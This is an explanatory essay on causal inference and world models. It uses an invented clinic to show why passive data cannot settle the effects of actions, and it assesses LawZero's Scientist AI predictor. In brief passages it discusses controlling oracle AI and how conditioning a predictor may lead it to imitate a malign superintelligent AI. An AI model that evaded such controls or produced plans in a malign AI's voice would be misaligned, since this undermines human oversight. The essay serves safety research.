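# Can a purely predictive world model answer the what-if questions that planners ask?

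## What a planner asks of a world model

A world model predicts how an environment will develop, sometimes given a proposed action. The environment can be a table of objects in front of a robot arm, a road, a hospital ward or a national economy. Engineers usually train the model on recordings, adjusting it until its predictions of the next moment match what was recorded. A planner is any person or program that chooses an action by comparing the predicted results of several. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a common way to combine the two. The planner considers many possible sequences of actions, runs the model forward under each, and measures how far each predicted end state is from the goal. It then carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026)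 describes the model in such a system as an internal simulator, useful where real trials would be costly, slow or unsafe.

This kind of planning depends on predicting the results of actions that nobody has yet taken. But a purely predictive world model learns only what happens next in data it did not help produce. Researchers disagree on whether such a model can answer a planner's questions reliably, or whether that requires experiments and perhaps an agent to run them. Economists faced the same problem decades ago, when they used statistical models of past behaviour to advise on new policies. The problem also matters for AI safety proposals such as Scientist AI, the research organisation LawZero's plan for a non-agentic predictor. Non-agentic means that nobody trains or builds the predictor to choose its outputs for their effects on the world.

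### Three kinds of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl sorts questions by the information needed to answer them. The simplest are about what will happen next, given what one sees. A shopkeeper who sees a customer pick up toothpaste can predict from old receipts that the customer is more likely than most to buy floss. Interventional questions are about what would happen if one took some action, such as doubling a price. Old receipts are a poor guide to that, even if they include earlier price rises, because those rises happened under different market conditions and customers may react differently this time. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular past event had the action been different, such as whether my headache would have gone away if I hadn't taken aspirin. Here,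 "what-if questions" means both interventional and counterfactual questions.

A planner choosing an action needs answers to interventional questions, because it has not acted yet. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that interventional questions typically look forward, while counterfactual ones look back. The planner most needs to know how one action's result would differ from another's, and a model can produce convincing futures while getting that difference wrong. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) calls this failure counterfactual collapse (machine-learning papers often use "counterfactual" for any action not taken, including future ones). It proposes a training objective that pushes apart the predicted futures of different actions, even when those futures look alike. With this objective,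 planning succeeded in 74.6% of attempts to push partly hidden objects, compared with 65.1% for the strongest alternative. In a maze whose locations resemble one another, it succeeded in 78.9% of attempts, compared with 67.3%.

Learning from a particular failure calls for a counterfactual answer. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes a robot arm that pushes a red block into a blue one and fails to separate them. It would help the robot to know which push would have separated these two blocks, given their actual weight and friction and the same chance disturbances. To work this out, the model infers the hidden properties of the situation from how the blocks moved, replaces the push with another one, and predicts the result with everything it inferred held fixed. The push that would have worked becomes the starting point for the retry. An average over all the blocks in the training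 data would be less useful because it blends heavy blocks with light ones.

### Seeing an action and imposing one

The standard tool for separating these questions is the structural causal model, a set of equations that define each variable in terms of its causes and independent noise. Imposing an action, written do(action), means replacing the equation that normally determines the action with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. Observing an action instead means selecting the cases in which it occurred, along with whatever led to it.

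*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the gap between observing a value and setting it with two dice. Someone rolls them out of sight and announces only their sum and their difference. If the announced sum is two, both dice must show a one, so the difference is zero. But if the announcer decides to say "two" whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is zero stays at 1/6, because changing the announcement doesn't change the dice. In symbols, P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) is 1, while P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) is 1/6.

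To answer a counterfactual, we use the same equations, but we first work out which noise values fit what actually happened. We then keep those values and impose the different action.

### An invented clinic

The following clinic is made up, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Half of its patients are severely ill and half mildly. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe patients 50% recover with treatment and 30% without it; among mild patients the figures are 90% and 80%. Treatment therefore helps both groups. For 1,000 patients the results are these:

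| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

A predictive model that learns from the bottom row will forecast a 58% chance of recovery for a treated patient and 70% for an untreated one. Both forecasts are accurate. A patient whose doctors withheld treatment is probably a mild case, so 70% is the right forecast if nothing else is known about the patient. But a planner that interprets the difference between the forecasts as the effect of treatment will conclude that treatment does harm and will stop it. Treating no one gives 55% recovery (30% of the severe half plus 80% of the mild half). Treating everyone gives 70%, which is the same as the forecast for untreated patients only by coincidence. The planner expects 70% recovery and gets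 55%. Its regret, the difference between the results of the best available action and the one it chose, is 15 percentage points. Data from a million more patients at the same clinic would make the 58% and 70% estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

The doctors' habit of treating mostly severe cases is the behaviour policy, the rule or habit that determined the actions in the data. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome that makes their correlation differ from the action's effect.

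Confounding can make an action look better or worse than it is. In a worked example by Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors prescribe a drug in response to a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Survival is 74% among those who take the drug and 32% among those who do not, but it would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, give a more extreme example, in which nobody who receives the better of two treatments recovers, because doctors reserve it for the oldest patients.

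It is also not enough for a model to take the current state into account along with the action, as many world models do. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a stock manager whose orders depend on the stock level and on operating errors that the store does not record. These errors also affect profit. For days with empty shelves and no new order, the expected profit in the logs is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the store imposed the decision not to order on days with empty shelves, the expected profit would be 0.82.

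These examples are all constructed, but the mistake is a current concern in medicine, where hospitals use predictions of outcome to decide whom to treat. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a cancer centre that wants to reserve palliative radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest. Its model accurately predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, so the centre treats patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats the wrong people. They conclude that accurate predictions on historical data, even when confirmed on data from other hospitals, don't guarantee that decisions based on the model will help patients.

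### When the records are enough

The invented clinic's records can give the right answer if they include severity. One weights the recovery rate of treated patients in each severity group by that group's share of all patients, instead of its share of the treated: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 55%. The effect is then identifiable, which means that unlimited data of this kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. The assumption here is that doctors choose whom to treat based on severity and nothing else that affects recovery. Pearl points out that with only these three variables the assumption has no testable implications, so the answer depends entirely on it.

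Without data on severity, the treatment's effect is not identifiable. Suppose doctors at a second clinic decide whom to treat by tossing a coin, and the treatment really is harmful, so 58% of patients recover with it and 70% without it. If neither clinic records severity, their records are identical, with half of the patients treated and the same two recovery rates. The best policy is to treat everyone at the first clinic and no one at the second, but no method of analysis can use those records alone to tell the clinics apart.

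The data must also cover the actions and situations that the planner asks about, a requirement called support. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, there would be no data on what happens to severe patients without treatment, even if the records showed who was severe. Park and Lee's clinic has this problem because treatment there depends only on age. Even with every patient's age recorded, there would be no data for comparing treatments among patients of the same age.

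Yang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for world models that take an action as input. What follows an action in the logs matches the effect of imposing that action if the behaviour policy used only recorded information, the logs cover the action, and some standard technical assumptions hold. Their proof shows that a hidden cause of the outcome does not bias the estimate unless it also influences the choice of action, which makes it a confounder. For example, suppose some patients carry a gene that speeds recovery, and neither the doctors nor anything that guides their choices reflects it. The estimated average effect of treatment is still correct, though forecasts for individual patients are less certain.

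Counterfactual questions are harder to answer, even with perfect records. For example, a doctor might ask whether treatment would have helped a severe patient who went untreated and did not recover. Of every 100 severe patients, 50 recover with treatment and 30 without. If treatment never harms anyone, it rescues 20 of the 70 who would otherwise fail to recover, so the probability that it would have helped this patient is 29%. But it could instead rescue 50 of those 70 and prevent the recovery of all 30 who would have recovered without it, which would make the probability 71%. A randomised trial would find the same recovery rates in both cases. Yang and colleagues show that this holds generally: logged data can fix the average effect of switching actions, but not the effect in an individual case or the probability that the switch does harm. Someone who had the full structural causal model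 could calculate the answer. In Bareinboim and colleagues' drug example, the chance that the drug would have saved a patient who died untreated is about 2%. No experiment could sample this figure directly, because patients who have died untreated cannot then be given the drug.

### Four grades of data

World models learn from very different kinds of data, and it helps to grade the data by what it records about actions and who chose those actions.

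The lowest grade is observation without recorded actions, mainly video. Suppose a camera in the invented clinic records how ill each patient looks and who recovers, but not who takes the medicine. A model could learn from the footage that 46% of severe patients recover. That figure averages over what the doctors usually do, so it falls between the 50% who recover with treatment and the 30% who recover without it. Zhu notes that all predictors of this type average over the behaviour in their data, which limits their use for planning. Engineers can partly remedy this by training a second model on a small set of labelled recordings to infer which action led from one frame to the next. They can also let a system such as Genie learn its own action codes from unlabelled video, though someone must still connect those codes to commands that a robot can execute.

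Logs with actions, such as the clinic's records, are the next grade of data. Other people chose those actions, for reasons the log may not contain. This is why Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee count watching another agent act as passive observation, even if that agent chose deliberately.

Records of other people's experiments are another source of evidence. A published trial that assigned the clinic's patients by coin toss would report 70% recovery with treatment and 55% without. Such a record is more informative than an ordinary log because the reader knows that a coin decided who was treated. The two clinics with identical records show how little one can infer from the figures without that knowledge. Language models receive trial reports mixed in with everything else. Zhu observes that internet text contains extensive descriptions of actions and their consequences. Some of those descriptions are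 reports of controlled trials, but many more are anecdotes.

Experiments that the system itself chooses rank highest. The system can try a dose or a type of patient that no earlier study covered, and so collect data where the planner needs it. Pearl remarks that AI planners gain interventional knowledge this way, by trying the actions available to them.

Much of the dispute over predictive world models depends on which of these grades count as passive. Pearl writes that no amount of passive observation can yield interventional answers, a claim the causal hierarchy theorem makes precise. He treats randomised trials as a separate source of such answers, so "passive" here covers video and ordinary logs. On a broader definition, passive data are any data whose collection the model did not influence, and these include the results of every published trial. Someone who accepts Pearl's claim can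 therefore still believe that a model trained on the medical literature could correctly predict what the clinic's treatment would do, even if it had never treated a patient.

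## The view that passive data cannot answer what-if questions

Pearl and the researchers who build on his work hold that no amount of watching a system will reveal what would happen if one acted on it. Pearl applied this to machine learning in *The Book of Why*. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, quote his claim that deep-learning systems with only observational data and no causal model "will never be able to answer questions about interventions". Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, takes the same position on AI for science, arguing that larger models can learn any pattern in their training data, but that these patterns are correlations. Knowledge of what happens when someone disturbs a system, on this view, has to come from interacting with the world or with a reliable causal model of it. These arguments use "passive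 data" in Pearl's narrow sense, which excludes records of experiments.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The view rests on a theorem that Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2020. They sort the facts about a system into observational, interventional and counterfactual layers, which match Pearl's three kinds of question. A complete structural causal model determines all three layers. The theorem addresses whether someone who lacks that model but knows one layer perfectly, as if from unlimited data, can work out a higher one.

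For a given system, a higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if every structural causal model that matches the system on the lower layer also matches it on the higher. If the second layer collapsed to the first, one could train any causal model until it fitted the observations, impose actions in it and trust the results, even if its equations were wrong.

The theorem is that collapse almost never happens. The structural causal models for which any layer collapses form a set of measure zero, which is as small a part of the whole as a line is of a square. A structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has zero probability of collapse. The proof covers systems without causal loops that have finitely many variables, each with finitely many values.

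The word "almost" is needed only for the step from experiments to counterfactuals. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a switch is on, and a lamp is lit exactly when the switch is on. Experiments with the switch then settle every counterfactual, because no noise comes between switch and lamp. Systems this simple are the exceptions. The step from observation to intervention, which is the one planners need, has no exceptions. For every system, some other causal model would generate exactly the same observations but respond differently to at least one action.

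For any system, one can build a rival model that fits the same passive data but predicts different effects of actions. If some variable in the system affects another, the rival can have a single hidden variable that sets all the observed ones, with probabilities chosen so that each combination of values is as frequent as before. In that model, acting on one observed variable changes none of the others. If no variable affects another, the rival can include an effect that the data don't reveal. In Bareinboim and colleagues' example, half the patients take a drug, half recover, and the two are uncorrelated. The drug may do nothing, or there may be a quarter of the patients who would recover only with the drug and never receive it, in which case giving it to everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

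The proof for the step from experiments to counterfactuals is similar. It rearranges how individual cases would respond while keeping the result of every possible experiment the same.

### Models A, B and C

The invented clinic illustrates the theorem when severity is missing from its records. Only four numbers remain: 29% of patients were treated and recovered, 21% were treated and did not recover, 35% were untreated and recovered, and 15% were untreated and did not recover.

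Model A correctly describes the clinic, with severity as a hidden confounder. Model B describes the second clinic, where doctors toss a coin to decide whom to treat and treatment lowers recovery from 70% to 58%. In Model A, the 29% of patients who were treated and recovered consists of severe patients (20%) and mild ones (9%). In Model B, half the patients are treated and 58% of those recover, which also gives 29%. The other three numbers match too.

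Model C, a third possibility, is the rival from the first construction in the proof. Each patient has a hidden trait that determines in advance both what the doctor will decide and whether the patient will recover. Treatment has no effect, so 64% recover whatever the clinic does.

| Model | What decides treatment | Recovery if the clinic treats everyone | Recovery if it treats no one | Best policy |
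|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | Mostly severity | 70% | 55% | Treat everyone |
| B | Chance | 58% | 70% | Treat no one |
| C | A trait that also decides recovery | 64% | 64% | No difference |

A planner that relies on Model B when Model A is true has the same 15-point regret as before. If B were true and the planner relied on A, it would treat everyone and get 58% instead of 70%, a regret of 12 points.

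Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point with an example about medical AI. Patients choose between an AI physician and a human one, and 90% of those who choose the AI survive the year, compared with 80% of those who choose the human. An official who read only these figures might send everyone to the AI. In the example's causal model, 89% would survive if everyone went to the AI, and 94% would survive if everyone went to the human.

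A randomised trial would expose this error but would still not reveal the best policy. Patients who would choose the AI survive more often with the human (98% against 90%), while those who would choose the human survive more often with the AI (85% against 80%). The best policy is therefore to give each patient the physician they would not have chosen, and about 95% would then survive. Finding that policy requires knowing how patients who would choose one physician would fare under the other, which is a third-layer fact. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, point out that experimenters can still measure it through counterfactual randomisation, in which they record what each patient would have chosen and then assign the treatment at random. Other third-layer facts cannot be measured by any experiment.

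### What the records establish without assumptions

The clinic's records do rule some things out. Half of the patients received treatment, and a policy of treating everyone would change nothing for them, so the 29% who recovered with treatment would still recover. About the other half the records are silent. At worst none of them would recover with treatment, and at best all of them would. Recovery under a policy of treating everyone therefore lies between 29% and 79%. For a policy of treating no one, the same reasoning starts from the 35% who recovered untreated and gives a range of 35% to 85%. In symbols, the first range is

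P(treated and recovered) ≤ P(recovered | do(treat)) ≤ P(treated and recovered) + P(untreated).

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, use an inequality of this form and note that it holds universally. The only assumption is that treatment works the same way whether a doctor chooses it or a planner imposes it.

The effect of treatment is the difference between the two policies, and it could be anything from a loss of 56 points (29% minus 85%) to a gain of 44 (79% minus 35%). This range is 100 points wide, as it would be at any clinic with two options and a yes-or-no outcome, because the uncertainty about each policy equals the share of patients who did not get that option, and the two shares add up to 100%. The range also always includes zero, so no one can tell from passive records of this kind alone whether one option works better than the other.

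The range is wider for actions that people rarely take, and planners often ask about such actions. If the clinic had treated only 1% of its patients, the range for treating everyone would be 99 percentage points wide. For a drug that nobody has taken, the range runs from 0% to 100%.

### Larger networks and more data

A neural network will not necessarily learn the true model by itself, however large it is. Xia and colleagues defined neural causal models, which are structural causal models whose equations are neural networks. They proved that for any structural causal model there is a neural one that matches it on all three layers of the causal hierarchy. They also proved that the causal hierarchy theorem still applies, so a neural causal model that fits the observations perfectly is almost never guaranteed to give the right answers about actions.

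A network flexible enough to represent Model A can represent B and C as well. Training adjusts the network until the recorded data are as probable as possible, but all three models assign the same probability to every record the clinic could produce. Neither the training data nor a test on fresh records from the same clinic can therefore distinguish between them, and adding more patients does not help. Which model the network ends up closest to depends on its architecture, its starting values and other factors unrelated to medicine. Bareinboim and colleagues add that more computing time does not help either.

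Xia and colleagues devised a test for whether the answer to a question is identifiable. Their algorithm trains two networks to fit the same data, one while minimizing the predicted result of an action and the other while maximizing it. If the two predictions match, the data and the assumptions identify the answer, and otherwise they do not. For the clinic without severity, and with no limit on hidden causes, two perfectly trained networks would predict 29% and 79%. Simulations of eight small systems, four with an identifiable effect and four without, supported the method.

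The algorithm takes its assumptions from a causal diagram, which shows which variables may influence which others and which pairs may share a hidden cause. Suppose an engineer supplies a diagram for the clinic in which treatment and recovery share no hidden cause. Both networks now predict that 58% of patients would recover if everyone received treatment. This answer is unique, but it is 12 percentage points too low for the true clinic because the diagram is wrong.

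### Assumptions that nobody can verify

The clinic's records cannot test the assumption behind its diagram, because Models A and B produce the same records, but an experiment could. If doctors assigned treatment by coin toss, 70% of treated patients would recover under Model A and 58% under Model B.

Ibeling and Icard show that no experiment can verify an assumption strong enough to turn experimental results into answers to every counterfactual question. They call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of statistical tests that become practically certain to accept it when it is true, as data accumulate, and that keep the risk of accepting it when it is false below a fixed limit. If a verifiable hypothesis is true of one system, it must also be true of all systems with nearly the same probabilities, because a finite amount of data cannot distinguish between them. The systems in which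 experiments settle every counterfactual form what topologists call a meager set, which is too sparse to contain all the close neighbours of any of its members. An assumption that lets experiments settle every counterfactual can be true only of systems in this set, so it cannot be verifiable.

One such assumption is that treatment never harms anyone. A trial could refute it by showing that fewer patients recover with treatment than without. But showing that more patients recover with treatment would not confirm it, because treatment might still have harmed a few.

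This topological version strengthens the original theorem in two other ways. It does not depend on how one measures the size of a set of models, a choice that critics of "measure zero" arguments sometimes question. It also extends to systems with infinitely many variables, such as processes that unfold over time without end. Yang and Bareinboim describe the resulting general trade-off, in which a causal model with stronger assumptions can answer more questions but is harder to falsify.

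### The case against Scientist AI

LawZero wants its system to reason causally. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a system that "builds causal models of what is and might otherwise have been". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Ghosn and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current design, a predictor trained on a fixed dataset of natural-language statements, each marked with its context. The predictor approximates the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities reached by updating some initial probabilities on the data. Yoshua Bengio, who leads this work, also co-wrote *The Causal-Neural Connection*.

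A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, uses Pearl's argument to criticize the project. Its author sees a tension between Bengio's wish for causal models and a method based on conditional probabilities, which describe associations. The author argues that without causal assumptions or actions, nobody can deduce the correct causal model from any amount of training data. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, lets an AI discover new causal relations, but Bengio considers it the most dangerous kind of training. The author therefore expects LawZero to fall behind laboratories that let their systems explore.

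The clinic example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a Bayesian predictor had only the clinic's records and assigned probability only to Models A and B. Every record is equally probable under both models, so the records would never change the probabilities it gives them, and the policy it favours would depend on the probabilities it started with. If it started at 50% for each, it would predict that 64% of patients recover if everyone is treated and 62.5% if no one is, which favours treatment. If it started at 40% for A and 60% for B, it would predict 62.8% and 64%, which favours no treatment.

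One reader of the post replied that causal assumptions are easy to find. The reader's examples were that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they use causal language. Another comment countered that the order of events would not help much, and that a system that collects causal claims from human writing is an index of knowledge rather than a scientist.

The comment about the order of events is right in the clinic's case, since treatment comes before recovery in all three models. Causal language is a more promising source. A textbook that describes how doctors treat the sickest patients first would favour Model A over Model B, but the clinic's records contain no such description. The post's argument is sound for a predictor that has only ordinary logs and no reason to prefer one causal model to another. But its premise explicitly allows for causal assumptions,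 and a dataset of statements may supply some. As for the objection about the index, a planner deciding whether to treat patients can use a correct causal claim even if someone else discovered it. The objection is stronger when the planner asks about something that nobody has studied yet.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns whole layers, and one unanswerable question is enough to prevent a collapse, so other questions may still have answers. If the doctors had treated every patient, the records would show what happens when everyone is treated. Even the actual records imply that at least 29% of patients would recover if everyone were treated, which is enough for a planner who only needs more than a quarter to recover. They also support the forecast that 64% will continue to recover if the doctors and patients stay as they are.

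The theorem also allows for added assumptions that make observational data sufficient. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result and devote much of their work to the conditions under which observational data suffice. If the clinic recorded severity and one could assume that nothing else guided the doctors, the records would yield Model A's answers. Pearl's verdict on deep learning likewise applies only to systems without a causal model. Ibeling and Icard cite a result that observational data determine the entire causal model if all effects are linear, the noise does not follow a bell curve and no variables share hidden causes.

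The theorem also treats every structural causal model as a real possibility, however contrived. Model C requires a trait that governs both the doctors' decisions and the patients' recovery so completely that treatment makes no difference to anyone. Someone who knows how doctors work could reasonably consider this far-fetched and give it little weight, but that judgement is an assumption that must come from outside the clinic's records.

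Finally, the theorem is about the kind of data, regardless of who collected them. Answering an interventional question requires knowledge from the interventional layer or the layer above. A planner could get that knowledge by reading a published coin-toss trial of the clinic's treatment, which would rule out Models B and C. Duraisamy goes further than the theorem in claiming that nobody can passively observe interventional knowledge in static data, but an archive of trial reports is static and contains the results of interventions.

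## The view that a non-agentic predictor can answer them

A system might learn to answer what-if questions without acting itself, if its data can include the results of other people's interventions. Some people who worry about powerful AI agents have hoped for such a system for more than a decade, because it could advise on plans without carrying them out.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called this kind of system "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore. A tool calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given its existing data, and explains the calculation, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Some people had objected that a tool would have to gather data,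 which is itself a way of acting. Karnofsky replied that a tool would treat its data as fixed and, if more data would help, explain what to collect and why.

Tools and agents make the same what-if calculation, and the argument for tools relies on the undefended assumption that existing data can support it. Route planning makes this seem easy because a road is the same length whoever drives it, but the recovery rate in a clinic's records depends on whom the doctors chose to treat.

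In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed a related idea, oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They mainly studied how to control such a system, and found considerable difficulties even in this narrow role.

A later proposal is to get useful answers from a powerful predictor by conditioning it, which means telling it that something has happened and asking what else is likely to be true. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) warn in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that asking for better answers means conditioning on something less likely, which adds risk. For instance, if the predictor assigns some probability to a malign superintelligent AI already existing, it may attribute a surprisingly good plan to that AI and predict what it would write.

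Conditioning on an action also amounts to observing it, but a planner needs to know the result of imposing it. Suppose a planner tells the predictor that the invented clinic treated every patient last month, and asks what percentage recovered. The answer depends on why the clinic did that. If the most likely reason is an epidemic that made everyone severely ill, the right prediction is 50%, the recovery rate of severe patients with treatment. But if the clinic treated everyone in an ordinary month, 70% would recover.

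### How Scientist AI would weigh causal models

Scientist AI is meant to avoid this mistake by reasoning about causes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the data. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to more probable theories.

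A theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the observed data. The prior halves with each extra bit (binary digit) needed to write the theory down, which favours simple theories. A theory ten bits longer than another therefore starts with 1/1024 of its weight. An ordinary network might settle on Model A or Model B, but Scientist AI would keep both. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, it would report an averaged probability of harm.

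The proposal argues that the world model can be learned from a modest amount of data because rules are often much simpler than their consequences. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing it well takes a large neural network. Once the system has the rules, it can generate as many synthetic examples as it needs to train the inference machine, so its answers keep improving with more computing power. But computing power only brings the answers closer to what the weighted theories imply, and the weights depend on data from the real world. According to the proposal, a small number of well-chosen experiments could also, in principle, determine the laws of physics. Even if a short theory may need little data, those data must distinguish it from its rivals.

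Bengio and colleagues formalize the design in their 2026 paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The variables are statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A structural causal model has an equation for each statement, which specifies how its truth depends on the truth of other statements and on noise. There are far too many statements to list all the equations, so each causal model is a program that takes a statement and produces its equation.

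Each causal model is also a variable, which is true if all the model's equations hold. The system can therefore assign a probability to Model A, just as it does to rain in Montreal. A probability conditional on Model A can describe the effect of an action, because Model A specifies what causes what. This partly answers the LessWrong post's objection that conditional probabilities describe only associations.

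The prior gives every causal model some probability, and updating it on a fixed dataset produces a posterior. A neural network, the predictor, then learns to approximate this posterior. The posterior is the only optimum of the training objective, which does not reward the predictor for how its answers affect the world.

### Separating facts from reported claims

Most writing contains errors, opinions and lies, so the designers don't want the predictor to treat it as fact. Before training, a process called contextualization enters direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results as facts. It enters almost everything else as a record that someone made a claim, along with the source and date. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and the predictor would have to estimate whether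 this is true.

Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to rely on underlying facts because a single fact can explain many statements. If a chemical compound has some property, that fact accounts for what many people have written about it in different settings. A model without the fact would have to explain each statement separately.

The answer to a what-if question can depend on whether contextualization classifies a causal claim as a fact or as a reported claim. Suppose a textbook reports that the clinic's treatment raises the chance of recovery. If this were entered as a fact, it would immediately rule out Models B and C. If it were entered as a reported claim, it would only be evidence for Model A, and its strength would depend on how reliable textbooks have been. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, although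 no instrument can measure a causal effect directly, as a thermometer measures temperature. Bengio and colleagues likewise let the designers treat some scientific statements as facts. People's decisions about what to enter as fact can therefore put causal assumptions into the system along with its data. Contextualization does not yet have a finished algorithm, only a list of requirements.

### Imposing an action inside the predictor

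A question about one patient may depend on more unobserved facts than the predictor can average over. A component called the Explainer therefore proposes a few statements that are likely to matter. The predictor estimates how probable each one is and averages over the possibilities.

In the clinic, the Explainer might propose the statement "This patient is severely ill". If a doctor chose to treat the patient, the statement is 80% likely to be true, because 80% of treated patients are severely ill. The predicted chance of recovery is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. If a planner imposes treatment on a patient picked at random, the treatment is not evidence of how ill the patient is. The probability of severe illness stays at 50%, so the predicted chance of recovery is the correct 70%.

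The predictor must therefore learn that imposing an action provides no evidence about what came before it. Bengio and colleagues require that adding do(action) to a question change only the predictor's estimates of the future. To teach this, they suggest sampling parts of causal models, imposing actions in them and training the predictor on the results, written as statements with do(). They also suggest adding data from small real situations set up so that a prediction affects the outcome, which would be a kind of experiment run by people.

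Bengio and colleagues' formal requirement covers only one kind of action, the release of the predictor's own answers. Planners ask about medicines, taxes and pushes of a robot arm, so the training would have to cover those too. The paper's formal language also does not yet include statements with do(). Bengio and colleagues point to known techniques for adding them and leave the details to future work.

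This seems like a gap that engineers and mathematicians could fill, but sampled examples give the predictor no new evidence about which causal model is right. Examples from each model appear roughly in proportion to that model's weight, so the predictor learns only what each model implies about the action.

### A correct model and stable mechanisms

For the answers to be right, the system must be able to consider a correct causal model. Bengio and colleagues assume that it can, because natural language, mathematics and computer code can together express every known scientific model. The prior gives each of these models some weight, so the system cannot rule out Model A from the start.

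The system still has to find good theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares this search to looking for all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. The searcher can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot on the map. The proposal would give the system every theory that human scientists have already put forward, so it would at least not miss a known one. So far, researchers have tried the underlying methods only on theories short enough for small networks to generate.

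Every future variable must also have a past variable with an identical causal mechanism. In the clinic, a new policy replaces the doctors' way of choosing patients, but patients' bodies respond to treatment as they did before. Evidence from last year's patients can therefore bear on next year's policy.

The assumption is plausible for physics and much of medicine, but it is less useful when the shared mechanism is hard to see in the data. If nobody has ever taken a certain drug, the predictor has no past recoveries to learn from and would have to rely on deeper mechanisms, such as the chemistry of similar drugs. If people change their behaviour in response to a policy, the predictor would need a model of how they make decisions, as well as data on what they decided under the old policy.

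### What informative data can reveal

Bengio and colleagues also require the data to be informative. In symbols, as the dataset grows,

I(dataset; causal model) → I(observable variables; causal model).

Here, I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A large enough dataset must reveal as much about the causal model as all the observable variables together could.

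But the observable variables may not reveal enough. Bengio and colleagues explain the requirement informally as the data providing more and more information about the true causal structure, which suggests that the system will eventually find it. The formula guarantees less. If two causal models fit every observable variable equally well, the requirement can be met in full while the data do nothing to separate them. Bayes' rule shows what happens to their weights:

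P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

For Models A and B and the clinic's records, the first ratio on the right is always 1, so the odds between the models stay at their prior value.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some causal models are indistinguishable. In their example, one model has an object's mass in kilograms determining its mass in pounds, and the other has the reverse. This ambiguity is harmless because nobody can change one number without changing the other, but the ambiguity between Models A and B matters because they lead to opposite policy recommendations.

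Whether the requirement helps the planner therefore depends on what counts as observable. The paper's definition includes every statement that has some chance of ever being recorded, and everything that follows from such statements. If the clinic will only ever keep its ordinary records, the requirement is easy to meet but does not help the planner. If someone might one day run a coin-toss trial there and record the results, those results count as observable, and the data must eventually be as informative as the trial.

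Data like that would distinguish Model A from Model B, but assuming that such data will exist means assuming that someone will run the experiment or find equally good evidence. The requirement also describes what happens as data accumulate without end. A planner has to use a predictor trained on a fixed dataset, which may not yet include the trial.

### Choosing between 64% and 62.5%

If the system splits all its weight equally between Models A and B, a split that the clinic's records cannot change, the predictor averages the two models' answers:

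| Policy | Recovery if A is true | Recovery if B is true | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70% | 58% | 64% |
| Treat no one | 55% | 70% | 62.5% |
| Let the doctors decide as before | 64% | 64% | 64% |

These answers are honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense, meaning they are calibrated and not chosen for their effects. If there were many clinics with these records, half like Model A and half like Model B, treating everyone would produce 64% recovery on average, but each clinic would get either 70% or 58%.

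The answers are almost useless for choosing a policy. A planner who treats everyone because 64% is higher than 62.5% can expect 64% of patients to recover. Choosing between the two policies by coin toss gives an expected recovery rate of 63.25%, so following the predictor adds only 0.75 percentage points. The planner also has no reason to prefer treating everyone to leaving the doctors alone. Someone who knew which model was true could get 70% recovery in either case. Without that knowledge, the planner can expect six fewer recoveries per 100 patients. More computing power would not supply it, because 64% and 62.5% are already the exact posterior answers.

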